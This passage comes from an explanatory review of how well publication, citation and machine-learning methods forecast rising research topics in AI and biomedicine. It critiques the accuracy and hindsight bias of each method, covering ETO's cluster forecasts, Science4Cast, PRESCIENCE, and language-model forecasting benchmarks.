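| State space models | 3 | 11 | 42 | 126 |
| World models | 4 | 10 | 40 | 120 |

Retrieval-augmented generation lets a language model look up documents before it answers. A world model predicts how an environment will change in response to an action, so an agent can plan ahead.

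The written forecasts do not always match the rule. Khanbayov and Kurban expect reasoning to become one of the leading topics, with perhaps 500 or more papers a year by 2026 or 2027. But 500 would be only 2.3 times the 2025 count, so their forecast could come true and reasoning would still count as a false alarm.

Nobody appears to have repeated the count on the 2026 proceedings, and the forecast has two more years to run. The 2026 counts in *What Do We Expect from LLMs?* offer a partial check, since they cover only one kind of paper. The share of tests for agents rose, which fits the forecast. Tests of mathematics and formal reasoning grew in number but lost share, so the evidence for reasoning is mixed.

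Even if the forecasts for reasoning and agents prove correct, they provided little advance warning of a change in the best systems. OpenAI released o1, a language model trained to reason at length before answering, in September 2024. The jump from 47 papers to 216 came the year after, much as the surge in language-model papers followed GPT-3.

State space models are the most interesting candidate because they could replace the transformer. A transformer compares every word in a text with every other, so doubling the length of the text roughly quadruples the work. A state space model reads the text in order and updates a compact summary of what came before, so the work only doubles. Khanbayov and Kurban think a rapid rise in papers is likely by 2026 or 2027 if these models prove competitive on long texts and images. They compare the models with the transformers that entered computer vision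 in 2020 and 2021.

Citation counts had suggested the same thing earlier. Leiter, Belouadi and colleagues (2024) ranked 127,127 AI preprints from January 2023 to September 2024 by how many citations each had received compared with papers from the same week. Mamba, the best-known state space model, came sixth, and a version for images came 39th. Kolmogorov-Arnold networks, which replace a standard building block of neural networks, came 38th. Leiter and colleagues concluded that researchers were increasingly exploring alternatives to the transformer.

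Two years later, there is no public evidence that state space models have displaced transformers in the leading systems. The companies that build those systems publish little about their designs, and some may use state space layers alongside the standard ones. The 2025 count of 42 papers is 0.2% of the total, and even 126 papers would show only that more people were studying state space models.

### A forecast from citations in 2019

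The method that Leiter and colleagues used goes back to an explicit forecast. Eger, Li and colleagues (2019) collected about 4,800 language papers and 12,400 machine learning papers that appeared on arXiv between June 2017 and December 2018. They scored each paper by

z = (its citations − average citations of papers from about the same time) ÷ standard deviation of those citations,

where "about the same time" meant within ten days either way. One of them then sorted the 100 highest-scoring papers in each group by task and method.

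The score can rank a new paper above an older one with more citations. BERT, less than three months old and with 20 citations, ranked second among language papers, ahead of a paper with 261. The score also gives odd results when the numbers are small. A contest on detecting emotions in text ranked first with 18 citations, probably because the teams that entered cited it in their own papers.

There is good evidence that the score works for individual papers. The physicist Mark Newman used it to pick 50 papers that he expected to do well. His follow-up, *Prediction of highly cited papers* (2013), reports that they received 15 times as many citations over the next five years as a control group that started with the same number. Newman named the papers in advance, so hindsight could not have affected the choice.

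Eger and colleagues made predictions about whole topics by assuming that the leading ones would keep leading. They expected text generation to dominate language research, while work on representing words and sentences as lists of numbers would gradually decline. In machine learning, they expected reinforcement learning to lead, along with adversarial methods, which include generative adversarial networks (GANs) and attempts to fool neural networks.

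They do not seem to have scored this forecast, but their later work allows a rough check. Eger, Leiter and colleagues (2023) applied the same score to 20,843 papers from the first half of 2023. At least 18 of the top 20 were about large language models, which generate text, so the forecast for language research was right in its general direction. No paper in the top 40 had GANs in its title, nor did any in the list that Leiter and colleagues published a year later.

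The forecast that text representations would decline was wrong in the short run. Eger and colleagues had put BERT in that category, and within three years nearly half of computational linguistics papers cited it. The citation score had identified the most important language paper of the year within weeks, even though its category was forecast to decline. An analyst who grouped papers by method instead of task would have found BERT under "transformer" and might have drawn the right conclusion, but the citation counts didn't show which grouping to use.

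Reinforcement learning is harder to judge. Its share at the five big conferences barely changed between 2017 and 2025, so it never came to dominate research. Eger and colleagues noticed that only 5% of the top language papers used it, and left open whether language researchers would catch up. They eventually did, but the forecast included no date or mechanism.

Lists of leading papers also change quickly. When Leiter and colleagues updated theirs after eight months, 45% of the top 40 were new. Someone who predicts that the current leaders will stay ahead will be right about broad subjects for a few years, but about particular methods for much less time.

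### Rising and falling words in computer science

*Analyzing the State of Computer Science Research with the DBLP Discovery Dataset* (2022) summarises a broader test by Tattershall and colleagues (2020), who searched 2.6 million computer science papers from 1988 to 2017 for terms whose use was accelerating. They borrowed a method from stock traders, who compare short-run and long-run averages of a share's price and treat a widening gap as a sign of momentum. "Java" and "e-commerce" had peaked, "neural network" had peaked twice, and "deep learning" was still rising.

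Tattershall and colleagues then trained a classifier to predict whether a term would become more or less common, and it was right about 80% of the time. They used equal numbers of rising and falling terms, so guessing would have been right half the time. But predicting that a term will rise at all is much easier than predicting that it will triple.

The testing method probably also makes the result look better than it is. Tattershall and colleagues used cross-validation, which normally sets aside a random tenth of the cases, trains on the rest and repeats the process ten times. The classifier can therefore train on a later year before predicting an earlier one. Near-duplicates such as "convolutional neural" and "convolutional neural network" can also be split between the training and test data.

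Their live forecast, from 2017 to 2020, had most machine learning terms rising and some web and social media terms falling. It was broadly right about machine learning, but that was not difficult to predict five years after deep learning took the lead. The forecast also had "5G" rising and "5G network" falling.

### Looking backwards for precursors

Another way to look for warning signs is to take topics known to have matured and search earlier papers for what preceded them. Zhou, Zhao and colleagues (2026) did this in *BackTrend* for 25 AI topics that a European Commission report listed in 2024. They extracted candidate ideas from papers published from 2019 to 2023 and kept those that began small, grew steadily and then rose again in 2024. Because ideas can change names, they measured the 2024 rise by counting papers that cited the early work, whatever words those papers used. Two researchers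 then checked the 125 ideas that passed and kept 66.

These 66 ideas were spread over 18 of the 25 topics. Even with full hindsight, the search found no rising precursor for the other seven, which include "multimodal AI" and "epistemic AI", although strict filters or thin data could explain some of the gaps.

The 18 successes are weaker evidence of early warning than they seem. Each idea had to rise in 2024 to make the list, so the search leaves out ideas that looked just as promising in 2023 and then stalled. Without them, nobody can calculate precision. The ideas also come from papers about the mature topic itself. For example, one precursor of large language models is retrieval-augmented language models. A reader in 2023 might have used the growth of that topic to predict which kind of language-model research would expand next, but could not have used it to predict the arrival of language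 models.

### Topics that surged and then faded

Several topics in AI have grown quickly without becoming the basis of the leading systems, or have lost their place soon after. Neural machine translation was a leading subject at ACL, peaking in 2019 at 64 papers, or 4.4% of the conference's papers. The count has been roughly flat since 2022, while the conference has nearly tripled in size. People still translate with neural networks, but the topic lost its separate identity as general language models took over much of the work.

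Neural radiance fields rose and fell faster. Papers on them at CVPR, the main computer vision conference, peaked at 31 in 2023 and then declined as researchers moved to 3D Gaussian splatting, which reached 38 papers in 2025. Khanbayov and Kurban modeled their signature on both topics, so it covers fashions like these as well as lasting changes.

GANs are the most instructive case because two unrelated methods picked them at about the same time. They ranked first in the live forecast by Klavans and colleagues and also stood out in the citation scores of Eger and colleagues. Both results fit the record, since GANs were then the most striking way to generate images. By 2022, however, diffusion models had replaced them in the best-known image generators. GANs do not appear in the top 20 of Khanbayov and Kurban's popularity ranking for 2017 to 2025.

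Some surges last only months. Eger, Leiter and colleagues found the word "ChatGPT" in under 2% of new language and machine learning papers in January 2023 and in 6% by late March, after which its share declined. The phrase "large language model" overtook it and reached almost 12% in the week of 21 May. Final versions of ACL papers were also due then, so part of the peak probably reflects authors posting finished work at the same time.

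A lack of keyword bursts predicts the field's direction no more reliably than bursts do. Vasan and West found no powerful keyword bursts in AI between 2005 and 2012, the years just before deep learning took over.

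## Whether forecasts hold up in use and in other fields

Most scores for publication forecasts come from tests on past data, but one method has also been used in practice for several years. When Georgetown's ETO launched its Map of Science, it used the four-indicator formula of Klavans and colleagues, with one indicator changed, to flag clusters it expected to grow exceptionally. In 2026 ETO reported that only about 10% of the flagged clusters later surged.

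### How good 10% is

ETO gives no base rate for the live forecasts themselves, so a precision of 10% could be anywhere from barely better than picking clusters at random to about three times better. The low estimate uses a figure from the same ETO article, that under 9% of clusters surge, but this comes from data ETO assembled later to train a replacement for the formula. The high estimate uses a lower base rate. In 2021 Rahkovsky and colleagues expected only 3% to 4% of clusters to surge.

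On either reading, the formula did much worse in use than in tests on past data. The live forecasts had a critical success index (CSI) of at most 10%, because CSI can never exceed precision, and of about 5% if ETO flagged about as many clusters as surged.

| Test, on clusters with at least 20 papers a year | Papers that defined the clusters | Precision | CSI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Klavans and colleagues, second map, 2014 | Scopus, up to early 2019 | 38% | 30% |
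| Klavans and colleagues, first map, 2014 | Scopus, up to 2012 | 35% | 27% |
| Rahkovsky and colleagues, 2014 to 2016 | Four databases, up to the forecast date | about 24% to 29% | 17% |
| ETO, live use | Merged databases | about 10% | at most 10% |

The first two rows are totals of the published results for nine fields. The precision in the third row is estimated from the CSI, assuming 1 to 1.5 flags for every cluster that surged.

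### Why accuracy fell

Rahkovsky and colleagues blamed the drop from 27% to 17% on blurred clusters, which probably do explain most of it. They could match only about half of the non-Chinese references in their Chinese database, compared with about 75% of references in Web of Science. On average, only 24% of the works a review article cited were in the same cluster as the review.

Blurred clusters can't explain the further drop in live use, because the 17% already includes their effect. Later citations probably didn't inflate the test score either, since Rahkovsky and colleagues appear to have built each test map only from papers available at the forecast date. Small clusters are also an unlikely cause, because Georgetown made forecasts only for clusters with at least 20 papers in the past year.

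One possible cause is that the online map gets out of date. Between redraws, ETO adds new papers to existing clusters, which may change how many clusters surge. Klavans and colleagues saw something similar on their first map. When they included small communities, at least 5% of communities surged in forecast years at least three years before they drew the map, but the share dropped steeply for later years. They suspected that the algorithm could not yet detect communities with only a year or two of history, and that papers added afterwards went mostly to the larger communities.

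A fall in the base rate lowers precision even if the method is just as good at telling clusters apart. Suppose a method flags half of the clusters that surge and 3% of the rest. If 50 clusters out of 1,000 surge, it makes about 25 correct flags and 29 false ones, for a precision of 47%. If only 20 surge, it makes about 10 correct flags and still 29 false ones, for a precision of 25%.

ETO's sources also changed. At the end of 2021, Microsoft closed its academic database, one of the four that Rahkovsky and colleagues had merged. According to ETO, the map no longer covers papers available only in China-based journals. When a source disappears, clusters that relied on it seem to shrink and the others seem to grow, regardless of actual research activity.

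The pandemic may have contributed most to the formula's failure. The formula gives high scores to clusters that are at their peak and full of recent papers. In 2020 and 2021, these must have included many clusters on COVID-19, and interest in the disease later faded. ETO notes that the pandemic disrupted publishing worldwide, but does not attribute the formula's failure to it.

### How much hindsight adds

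Klavans and colleagues made forecasts for 2014 from two maps, only the second of which relied on later citations. Comparing the two gives a rough measure of hindsight leakage. The second map's CSI was three percentage points higher, but its precision was higher in five of the nine fields and lower in the other four.

Hindsight may have changed the share of communities that surged more than it changed the score. On the first map 3.8% of communities surged, compared with 5.4% on the second. In computing, the number of surging communities over the same three years rose from 172 to 253. This could easily happen if later citations drew papers together around topics that went on to succeed. A flagged community was about nine times as likely to surge as the average one on the first map, and seven times as likely on the second. The second map also used a better clustering algorithm, so the comparison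 doesn't isolate the effect of hindsight.

Databases add another kind of hindsight because they keep adding papers from past years. When Klavans and colleagues first drew their map, Scopus held 2.17 million papers from 2012. By 2018 it held 2.42 million, so an analyst at the time would have been missing about a tenth of that year's papers. For 1996, later additions were only 3%. The most recent year is the least complete, and it matters most in a formula that rewards recent growth.

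Analysts can also bring hindsight into a forecast by choosing indicators that turned out to work. Boyack and Klavans considered 81 indicators for their improved method, which make 3,240 possible pairs, and had only one forecast year on which to compare them. With more than 20,000 clusters, luck alone can't add much to the best pair's score, but that pair may suit the years after 2016 better than other periods.

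Klavans and colleagues proposed a cleaner experiment. They would map papers published up to 2013, then redraw the map each year, starting from the previous year's clusters. Each forecast would then use only what an analyst could have known at the time. They do not appear to have published the result.

### The replacement for the formula

ETO has replaced the formula with a small neural network that uses 141 features of each cluster, including its publication history, age, document types and number of collaborating countries. ETO trained the network on forecasts for 2015 to 2022, the last year whose three-year outcome was known, using data going back to 2000. ETO reports "huge gains in predictive power" over a version of the old formula without its weaker indicators.

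ETO trained the network on 80% of the clusters and tested it on the other 20%. This shows whether the network can make forecasts for clusters it wasn't trained on, but both groups cover the same years. If AI clusters boomed from 2019 to 2022, the network could learn this from the training clusters and apply it to AI clusters in the test set. A network used in 2026 can't learn from later years in this way, because nobody has data from 2028. A stricter test would train the network on forecasts up to 2019, whose outcomes were known by 2022, and score it on forecasts made in 2022.

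The clusters also give test forecasts an advantage that live forecasts lack. ETO last redrew the clusters in 2025, so a test forecast for 2015 covers groups of papers that the algorithm formed partly from citations made over the next several years. The old formula lost much of its accuracy when it moved from tests on past data to live use, and the new network has not yet made that move.

A flag from the network may also be weaker evidence of a surge than it seems. Only 9% of clusters surge, so a network could look accurate by never flagging one. To prevent this, ETO repeated the surging clusters in the training data until they made up half of it. The network flags any cluster whose estimated chance of surging is above 50%, but that estimate is based on data in which half of all clusters surge. At the real base rate of 9%, the threshold corresponds to a 9% chance. Unless ETO corrected for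 this, a flag means only that a cluster is more likely to surge than the average one.

Clusters currently flagged include those on vision-language models for controlling robots and on AI agents for space exploration. These forecasts cover 2026 to 2028, so nobody can score them until 2029.

### Forecasts of biomedical topics

In biomedicine, Ofer, Kaufman and Linial (*What's next?*, 2023) forecast the popularity of 125 topics five years ahead, measured as each topic's share of all papers in PubMed, the main biomedical database. Most of the topics, such as stem cells, lipids and MRI, came from the life sciences. The researchers trained models on earlier years and tested them on later ones. The models used past popularity, patents, the proportion of review articles and a language model's numerical summary of the topic's name.

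They report R², the fraction of the variation in outcomes that a forecast accounts for:

| What they forecast | Simple baseline | Best model |
|---|---|---|
| Popularity in five years (R²) | 0.973 | 0.991 |
| Percentage change in popularity (R²) | 0.004 | 0.447 |
| Whether popularity rises or falls (share correct) | 70% | 88% |

The popularity baseline uses only a topic's popularity five years earlier, and it scores 0.973 because the ranking of broad topics changes so little. Cancer, for example, was a huge topic five years ago and still is. But a topic's size is almost no help in predicting how fast it will grow, which is harder and more useful to predict.

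The best model's forecasts of percentage change were typically off by about 15 points, but the average error was 48 points because a few forecasts were wrong by a very large amount. Those were probably forecasts for topics whose popularity rose or fell sharply. Some topics, including cannabidiol, a compound from cannabis, became four or five times as popular in five years. These rare cases matter most to someone looking for the next dominant approach.

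Ofer and colleagues also tested their models on topics left out of the training data. The best R² for popularity on these topics was 0.92, from the simplest model, and adding the topic's name made the forecasts worse. Holding out topics can therefore be a harder test than holding out years. With only 125 topics, a model can learn patterns specific to each one, but these don't help it forecast a new topic. ETO has tens of thousands of clusters, and its network is more likely to make errors when conditions change from one period to the next.

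Ofer and colleagues acknowledge that their list of topics benefits from hindsight. They chose topics that are active today, so topics that disappeared are missing, and the average popularity of the rest rose over the decades, even as a share of all papers. Some of the topics came from a Wikipedia page on emerging technologies. The language model was trained on text up to 2018, so it may have learned which topics went on to succeed.

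The model also made forecasts for 2022 using only data up to 2017. It correctly predicted that CRISPR gene editing and machine learning would grow and that some topics, including MRI and antibiotics, would reverse their recent direction. Its prediction that influenza research would decline was wrong, probably because of COVID-19. But the published examples were selected from the model's strongest predictions, so they don't show how often it was right.

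The most promising new indicator in the study is the share of review articles. Topics about to decline had unusually many reviews relative to original research, perhaps because researchers write reviews once a field has matured. The evidence on patents is weaker. CRISPR publications correlated at 0.98 with patents filed a year earlier and 0.93 with patents filed the same year, but any two quantities that rise together will correlate strongly.

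The review indicator would need careful interpretation in AI because, since late 2025, arXiv has accepted computer science reviews only after peer review elsewhere. That policy would have lowered the share of reviews on arXiv whether or not the field was maturing.

### Picking out individual papers

Other researchers have tried to spot important papers instead of growing topics. In "Learning on knowledge graph dynamics provides an early warning of impactful research" (2021), James Weis and Joseph Jacobson of MIT described DELPHI, a machine-learning system trained on papers published between 1980 and 2019 in 42 biotechnology journals. It predicts whether a paper will rank in the top 5% on an age-adjusted measure of its position in the citation network. In a blinded test on past data, DELPHI identified 19 of 20 seminal biotechnologies from 1980 to 2014.

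The recall was 95%, but with only 20 cases the true figure could plausibly be as low as 75%. Recall also doesn't measure how many ordinary papers an analyst would have to read along with the seminal ones. The top 5% of 100,000 papers is 5,000 papers, so even with a perfect forecast of that group, experts would still have to do most of the work. Weis and Jacobson also named 50 papers from 2018 that they expected to reach the top 5%, which is a fairer test because they made the predictions in advance.

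DELPHI was proposed as an aid to building research funding portfolios. If funders use its forecasts to choose which lines of work to support, the extra money helps to make those forecasts come true, so their accuracy becomes harder to check later. A model that learns which authors and institutions usually attract citations could also put newcomers at a disadvantage.

*Searching for new breakthroughs in science*, by Winnink, Tijssen and van Raan of Leiden University, tested five algorithms on all the research articles from 1990 to 1994 in Web of Science. The researchers looked for distinctive patterns in the citations that well-known breakthroughs received in their first two to three years, then searched the 10% most cited papers for others with the same patterns. They called the papers they found "breakouts". A small subset counted as breakthroughs because, for example, they had led to a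 Nobel Prize or because reviews and patents still cited them decades later.

Winnink and colleagues concluded that the algorithms found many such papers and narrowed the search, but that experts would still have to judge which ones mattered. They don't claim that the algorithms would work equally well in every science. They also built the rules with hindsight, using papers already known to be breakthroughs. They designed the rules for discoveries that solve an obvious problem or explain puzzling findings, leaving out those made by chance, such as penicillin.

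Their method counts each citation as evidence of a paper's relevance, but researchers also cite work to refute it. In 1989 the chemists Martin Fleischmann and Stanley Pons reported nuclear fusion at room temperature. A burst of papers quickly followed, largely from people trying to repeat the experiment or disputing the claim, but cold fusion never became an established field. An algorithm based only on citation counts from the first two years could easily have misclassified this as a breakthrough.

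Winnink and colleagues also mention Hwang Woo-suk, a Korean researcher once regarded as a pioneer of stem cell research. His claims to have cloned human embryos and taken stem cells from them were fraudulent, and *Science* retracted the papers in 2006. The citations to his work may well have come from admirers, since most readers had no reason to doubt the results. In both cases, checking whether other laboratories could reproduce the result would have been a better guide than counting citations.

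### Whether fields grow along an S-shaped curve

Much older technology forecasting assumes that a new field grows slowly, then quickly, then levels off. The usual formula for the number of papers in year t is

N(t) = K ÷ (1 + A × e^(−rt)),

where K is the eventual ceiling, r is the early growth rate, and A sets how far below the ceiling the field starts. An analyst fits the curve to the first few years and reads off the ceiling.

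Early publication counts show how fast a field is growing but almost nothing about where it will level off. Suppose two fields each start with 5 papers a year and roughly double annually at first, but one will level off at 1,000 papers a year and the other at 10,000. After three years they publish about 39 and 40 papers a year, a difference well within the noise. After ten years they publish about 840 and 3,400.

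*Deeper into innovation forecasting* (2015) questions whether fields follow this curve at all. It reports evidence that most fields grow in sudden bursts, sometimes a hundredfold in about a year, possibly because scientists move in from neighbouring fields and attract others. Yearly publication counts can't show which mechanism drives the growth, so the paper also uses the number of different authors, new vocabulary and citation patterns. If a field can grow this fast, a three-year forecast is useful only when made after the jump has begun.

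The claim seems to contradict the picture of stable communities that Klavans and colleagues rely on, but the two use different measurements. A keyword count begins near zero when someone coins the name, so its rise looks explosive. A citation cluster can contain the older work that the new field grew out of, so its growth looks smoother. Some of the sudden jumps in AI keywords are therefore changes of name, but a forecaster may be unable to tell from the older cluster which new name will come out of it.

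### The conditions for a good forecast

The successful forecasts concerned large topics with a long record and a stable name. Ofer and colleagues found that RNA as a whole held a steady share of papers for decades, while the relative popularity of its subtopics changed. Work on ribozymes (RNA molecules that speed up chemical reactions) peaked around 2000, and the share of papers on CRISPR rose tenfold in ten years. RNA's overall popularity was easy to forecast, but forecasting the rise of CRISPR would have required knowing which part of RNA research would grow.

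Methods were also harder to forecast than research subjects. The hippocampus, a part of the brain, will remain a subject of research whatever tools people use. RT-PCR, a technique for detecting RNA, rose sharply between 2005 and 2010 and then fell just as sharply. Restriction enzymes, which cut DNA at specific points, were central to early molecular biology until newer tools replaced them. The dominant approaches to AI are methods too, so a better method can displace them while the underlying problem, such as translation or image recognition, stays the same.

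Communities with strong momentum are more likely than others to reach a new peak, but most do not do so the next year. Klavans and colleagues found 10,663 communities on their first map that were at their highest share ever in 2011. Of these, 31% set a new high the next year, versus 4% of communities whose best year was more than five years earlier.

By these criteria, publication forecasts suit AI as a whole, and by about 2014 they also suited deep learning. They are poorly suited to predicting a change of approach within AI, because the new approach is small, has a short publication record, often lacks a settled name, and can grow many times over in the three years a forecast covers. Forecasters also need to know when researchers will leave the old approach. Klavans and colleagues say they have no indicators for this, and suggest looking at the ages of the researchers who join and leave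 a community.

Large language models now meet most of the conditions for a good forecast. There are several years of data on them, and they already account for a large share of papers. So a forecast that they will keep a large share of AI research for the next few years is likely to be right. But an analyst would probably make the same forecast from much the same data in the year before a replacement appeared.

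## Whether machine learning forecasts research better than trend lines

The simplest way to forecast a research topic's growth is to extend its recent trend in a straight line. Machine learning models can use many more signals, and in tests on past data, ETO's neural network and the biomedical models of Ofer and colleagues both beat simpler rules. On several forecasting tasks in AI, machine learning often does only slightly better than counting what is already popular.

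### Extending the trends of 202 AI topics

Ajith, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *PRESCIENCE*, tested simple forecasts on about 98,000 arXiv papers from six AI-related categories. They used the language model GPT-5.4 to label each paper with every topic that applied from a list of 202. The task was to predict, from the papers of October 2023 to September 2024, how much each topic's publication share would change over the following year. They compared three main methods:

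- Linear extrapolation fits a straight line to a topic's monthly paper counts and extends it for another year.
- Citation momentum adds up the citations that the topic's papers have received so far.
- Author momentum adds up the past papers of the topic's authors, or their h-indices. (An author with an h-index of 20 has 20 papers with at least 20 citations each.)

Ajith and colleagues used one multiplier for all topics to convert the two momentum totals into paper counts. They chose it by using the first half of the training year to predict the second half.

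| Method | R² | Correlation | R² after ideal rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Author momentum (h-index) | 0.17 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Linear extrapolation | 0.15 | 0.52 | 0.27 |
| Author momentum (past papers) | −0.05 | 0.42 | 0.18 |
| Citation momentum | −2.37 | 0.61 | 0.37 |
| Same paper count for every topic | −11.29 | 0.14 | 0.02 |

Citation momentum has the highest correlation but a very poor R². Correlation measures whether forecasts and outcomes rise and fall together, regardless of their size. R² compares the forecasts' squared errors with the errors from predicting the average change for every topic, so a negative R² means the forecasts were less accurate than that average.

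Suppose the shares of three topics change by +1, 0 and −1 percentage points, and an analyst forecast +3, 0 and −3. The analyst ranked the topics correctly, and the correlation is 1. But the squared errors add up to 4 + 0 + 4 = 8, against 2 for a forecast of no change, so R² is 1 − 8 ÷ 2 = −3. Citation momentum overstated changes in much the same way, probably because a few famous papers can give a topic most of its citations without attracting papers in proportion.

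The last column is the square of the correlation, which is the R² each method would have had with the right scale. Citation momentum would then have accounted for 37% of the variation, but nobody knows the right scale until the year is over. The method could still help someone choose which topics to read about, though the straight line would be better for predicting how large a topic will be.

Because R² squares errors in share, it depends mostly on how accurate the forecasts are for large topics. The largest topic had about 13% of the labelled papers in the training year, so losing a tenth of its share would change it by 1.3 percentage points. The smallest had 12 papers, and a tenfold rise would change its share by only a quarter of a point. Ajith and colleagues do not list the topics with the largest forecast errors, so it is unclear how well the methods did on small topics that surged.

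The topic list also limits what the forecasts could have found. None of its 202 headings is for state space models or for language models trained to reason at length, though OpenAI released o1, a reasoning model, in the last month of the training year. Papers on reasoning models would have gone under older headings such as "chain-of-thought prompting" and "policy optimization".

Ajith and colleagues left machine-learning forecasts of topic trends to later work, so their test doesn't show whether such forecasts would beat trend lines. They did test AI agents on related tasks, such as predicting who will write a paper with a given author. Ranking people by how often they had written with that author before scored 0.40 on a scale where 1 is perfect, while an agent that spent 12 hours designing and testing its own method scored 0.49. The standard methods almost never identified a first-time collaborator.

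### Predicting which ideas researchers will combine

Machine learning scores much higher at predicting which known ideas will next appear together. Krenn, Buffoni and colleagues built a network from 143,000 arXiv papers on AI for Science4Cast, a 2021 contest described in *Predicting the Future of AI with AI* (2022). Each of its 64,719 nodes is a technical phrase, and a link joins two phrases if they have appeared in the same title or abstract. Contestants ranked 10 million unlinked pairs by how likely they were to gain a link within one, three or five years.

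The measure of success was AUC, the probability that a method ranks a randomly chosen pair that linked above a randomly chosen pair that did not. Guessing gives 0.5. The best methods reached 0.93, and they exceeded 0.995 for pairs that later appeared together in at least three papers.

Most of this success comes from the popularity of the phrases. Adding up the links that two phrases already have, with no learning, beat some of the machine-learning entries. Counting the neighbours that two phrases share consistently came close to the best entries. The winning approaches fed measures like these into a learning algorithm and did better than algorithms that found their own patterns in the network.

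Gu and Krenn (2024), in *Forecasting high-impact research topics via machine learning on evolving knowledge graphs*, used 37,960 concepts from optics and quantum physics to predict which pairs that nobody had studied together would collect many citations over the next three years. A neural network trained on data from 2016 to 2019 had an AUC of about 0.95 for 2019 to 2022. A network given only one measure, the overlap between two concepts' neighbours, reached 0.89, so the other 140 measures added much less than the first.

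Even with an AUC this high, most of the pairs a model flags can be wrong when successes are rare. The average pair in the test received 0.029 citations, so at most 29 pairs in 10,000 can have received ten or more. At one threshold, the model caught 83% of those pairs and wrongly flagged 10% of the rest. For every 10,000 pairs, that is at most 24 correct flags and about 1,000 false ones, so fewer than 2.5% of the flagged pairs reached ten citations. The model's highest-ranked pairs did much better, receiving over a thousand times as many citations as the average pair.

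The score also mixes two questions, whether anyone will study a pair and whether the result will matter. Gu and Krenn separated them by testing the model only on pairs that researchers later studied, where it had to distinguish those with at least 100 citations from those with five or fewer. The AUC fell to about 0.67, even though leaving out the cases in the middle makes the task easier. Among all pairs not yet studied by January 2023, the model ranked "renewable energy" with "cancer cell" highest, which Gu and Krenn call a very high-risk bet. The pair may have ranked first because both phrases are popular.

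### Why a new pair is not a new approach

A link records that two phrases appeared together, but not how researchers combined the ideas or whether the combination worked. When Google researchers introduced the transformer in 2017, papers had been discussing attention, its main mechanism, together with neural networks for about three years. The link already existed, so a link-prediction model had no new link to predict. The new step was to drop the other mechanisms that earlier networks had used and rely on attention alone, and the results showed that this worked.

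Science4Cast also predicts links only between concepts already on its list. Krenn and colleagues leave the prediction of new concepts as an open problem. A model has no link data for a phrase that has not yet been connected to others, so one team in the contest gave such phrases the average features of other recent newcomers. This improved the team's scores slightly, but it would treat a new concept as important as the transformer like any other new phrase.

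Even the list of phrases reflects some hindsight, because the researchers in both studies drew it from papers published up to the end of their data.

AUGUR, which looks for new topics before they have names, comes closer to predicting a change in the dominant approach. Gracia reports that its developers attribute its lower scores for recent years to topics that had not yet appeared in the reference list. If they are right, some forecasts counted as false alarms were correct but early. But even when AUGUR is right, it predicts only that a topic will appear near certain existing ones.

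A concept's place in the network is also a weak indicator of which approach is dominant. "Neural network" became the most connected phrase in 2005, when neural networks were out of favour. "Experimental result" overtook it in 2011, followed by "machine learning" in 2013, and "neural network" regained first place in 2015. Links accumulate over the years, so the leading phrase partly reflects past popularity. Some phrases also lead only because authors use them in every kind of paper.

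### Asking language models what comes next

Language models can forecast in sentences, so they do not need a fixed list of topics. *Can Large Language Models Forecast What Researchers Study Next?* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tests such forecasts with a benchmark called IdeaForecastBench. For each of 52 machine-learning topics on each of 12 monthly dates (624 episodes), a model received papers published up to that date and proposed five research ideas. A second language model then compared each idea with the ten most similar papers from the next three to four months and decided whether any matched.

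Models did best when they first condensed recent papers into a paragraph and forecast from that:

| Model | Episodes with at least one match | Ideas that matched | Breadth of ideas (0 to 12) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 76% | 30% | 3.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 95% | 53% | 6.6 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 95% | 55% | 6.5 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 53% | 17% | not measured |

The two Qwen2.5 models are small, so their lead over GPT-4.1 is suspicious. Li and colleagues had a language model rate how broad each idea in a sample was, without seeing which model wrote it or whether it had matched a later paper. The Qwen2.5 ideas were much broader. Across the sample, 41% of the broadest ideas matched a later paper, compared with 21% of the narrowest. A forecast that researchers will make language models more reliable, for example, will nearly always come true but gives a reader almost no information.

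Breadth may not explain the whole gap. Qwen2.5 kept most of its lead when Li and colleagues required a closer match, but they could not determine how much of the lead came from better forecasting. The matching is also uncertain, since human annotators in an earlier version of the study agreed only slightly more than expected by chance. An average of 313 papers followed each date, and many of them must already have been in progress by then. All 21 set-ups tested used a language model, so there is no simple baseline, such as repeating the main idea of a popular recent paper.

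More specific questions are harder. *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (Wu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) introduces CUSP, a benchmark of 17,429 questions based on 4,760 scientific advances from January 2024 to March 2026. About a quarter of the advances were in AI. On events after each model's training data ended, six models did well at choosing which of four methods would solve a problem. GPT-5.4 was right 79% of the time, against 25% for guessing. But when asked whether a specific advance would happen by a given date, all six were right between 45% and 53% of the time, no better than a coin toss.

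The models also expected advances too late. Their median error ranged from 4 months for LLaMA 3.3 to 26 months for GPT-4o, and was 6.5 months for GPT-5.4. The multiple-choice questions are a limited test because they include the right method among the options. When asked to propose a method themselves, the models wrote plausible plans that seldom resembled what researchers went on to do. GPT-5.4 scored 3.3 out of 10 on this task.

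On 100 of the AI advances, people given the same background material as GPT-4o answered 73% of the yes-or-no questions correctly, against 53% for the model. But they answered after the events, and some may have remembered more than they realised, even though Wu and colleagues told them to skip anything they recognised. Newer models might also close the gap. Wu and colleagues leave open whether their results extend to forecasting changes of paradigm.

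In BackTrend, Zhou and colleagues gave seven AI systems the name of a mature AI topic and asked for the early ideas that had led to it. The best system, DeepSeek-R1, had an F1 score of 10.1%. F1 is an average of precision and recall that is low if either is low. A score of 10.1% corresponds to a critical success index (CSI) of roughly 5%. The systems had to name at least ten ideas, but the reference lists had about two on average, so a list of ten that included both would score only 33%. The reference lists were also incomplete, since two reviewers judged about half of a sample of rejected answers to be plausible.

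A fairer measure is the share of reference ideas that appeared among a system's first ten answers. The best system scored 18.5%. All seven systems were worse at naming early methods than early problems, which fits the earlier evidence from biology that methods are harder to forecast than subjects. The systems also had an advantage over real forecasters because the question identified the topic that would succeed.

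Ajith and colleagues simulated a whole year of AI research. Their program chose teams of authors and the earlier papers each team would build on, and GPT-5 wrote a title and abstract for each new paper, which later simulated papers could cite. Over six runs, the simulated papers were less varied than the real ones from the same year, and they grew more alike as the year went on. A forecast based on such a simulation would probably underestimate changes of approach.

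### Remembering instead of forecasting

A language model trained on data up to 2025 may draw on information about the events of 2024 when asked to forecast them. This form of hindsight leakage is hard to remove because the information is stored in the model, and instructing the model to answer as if it were 2023 doesn't remove it.

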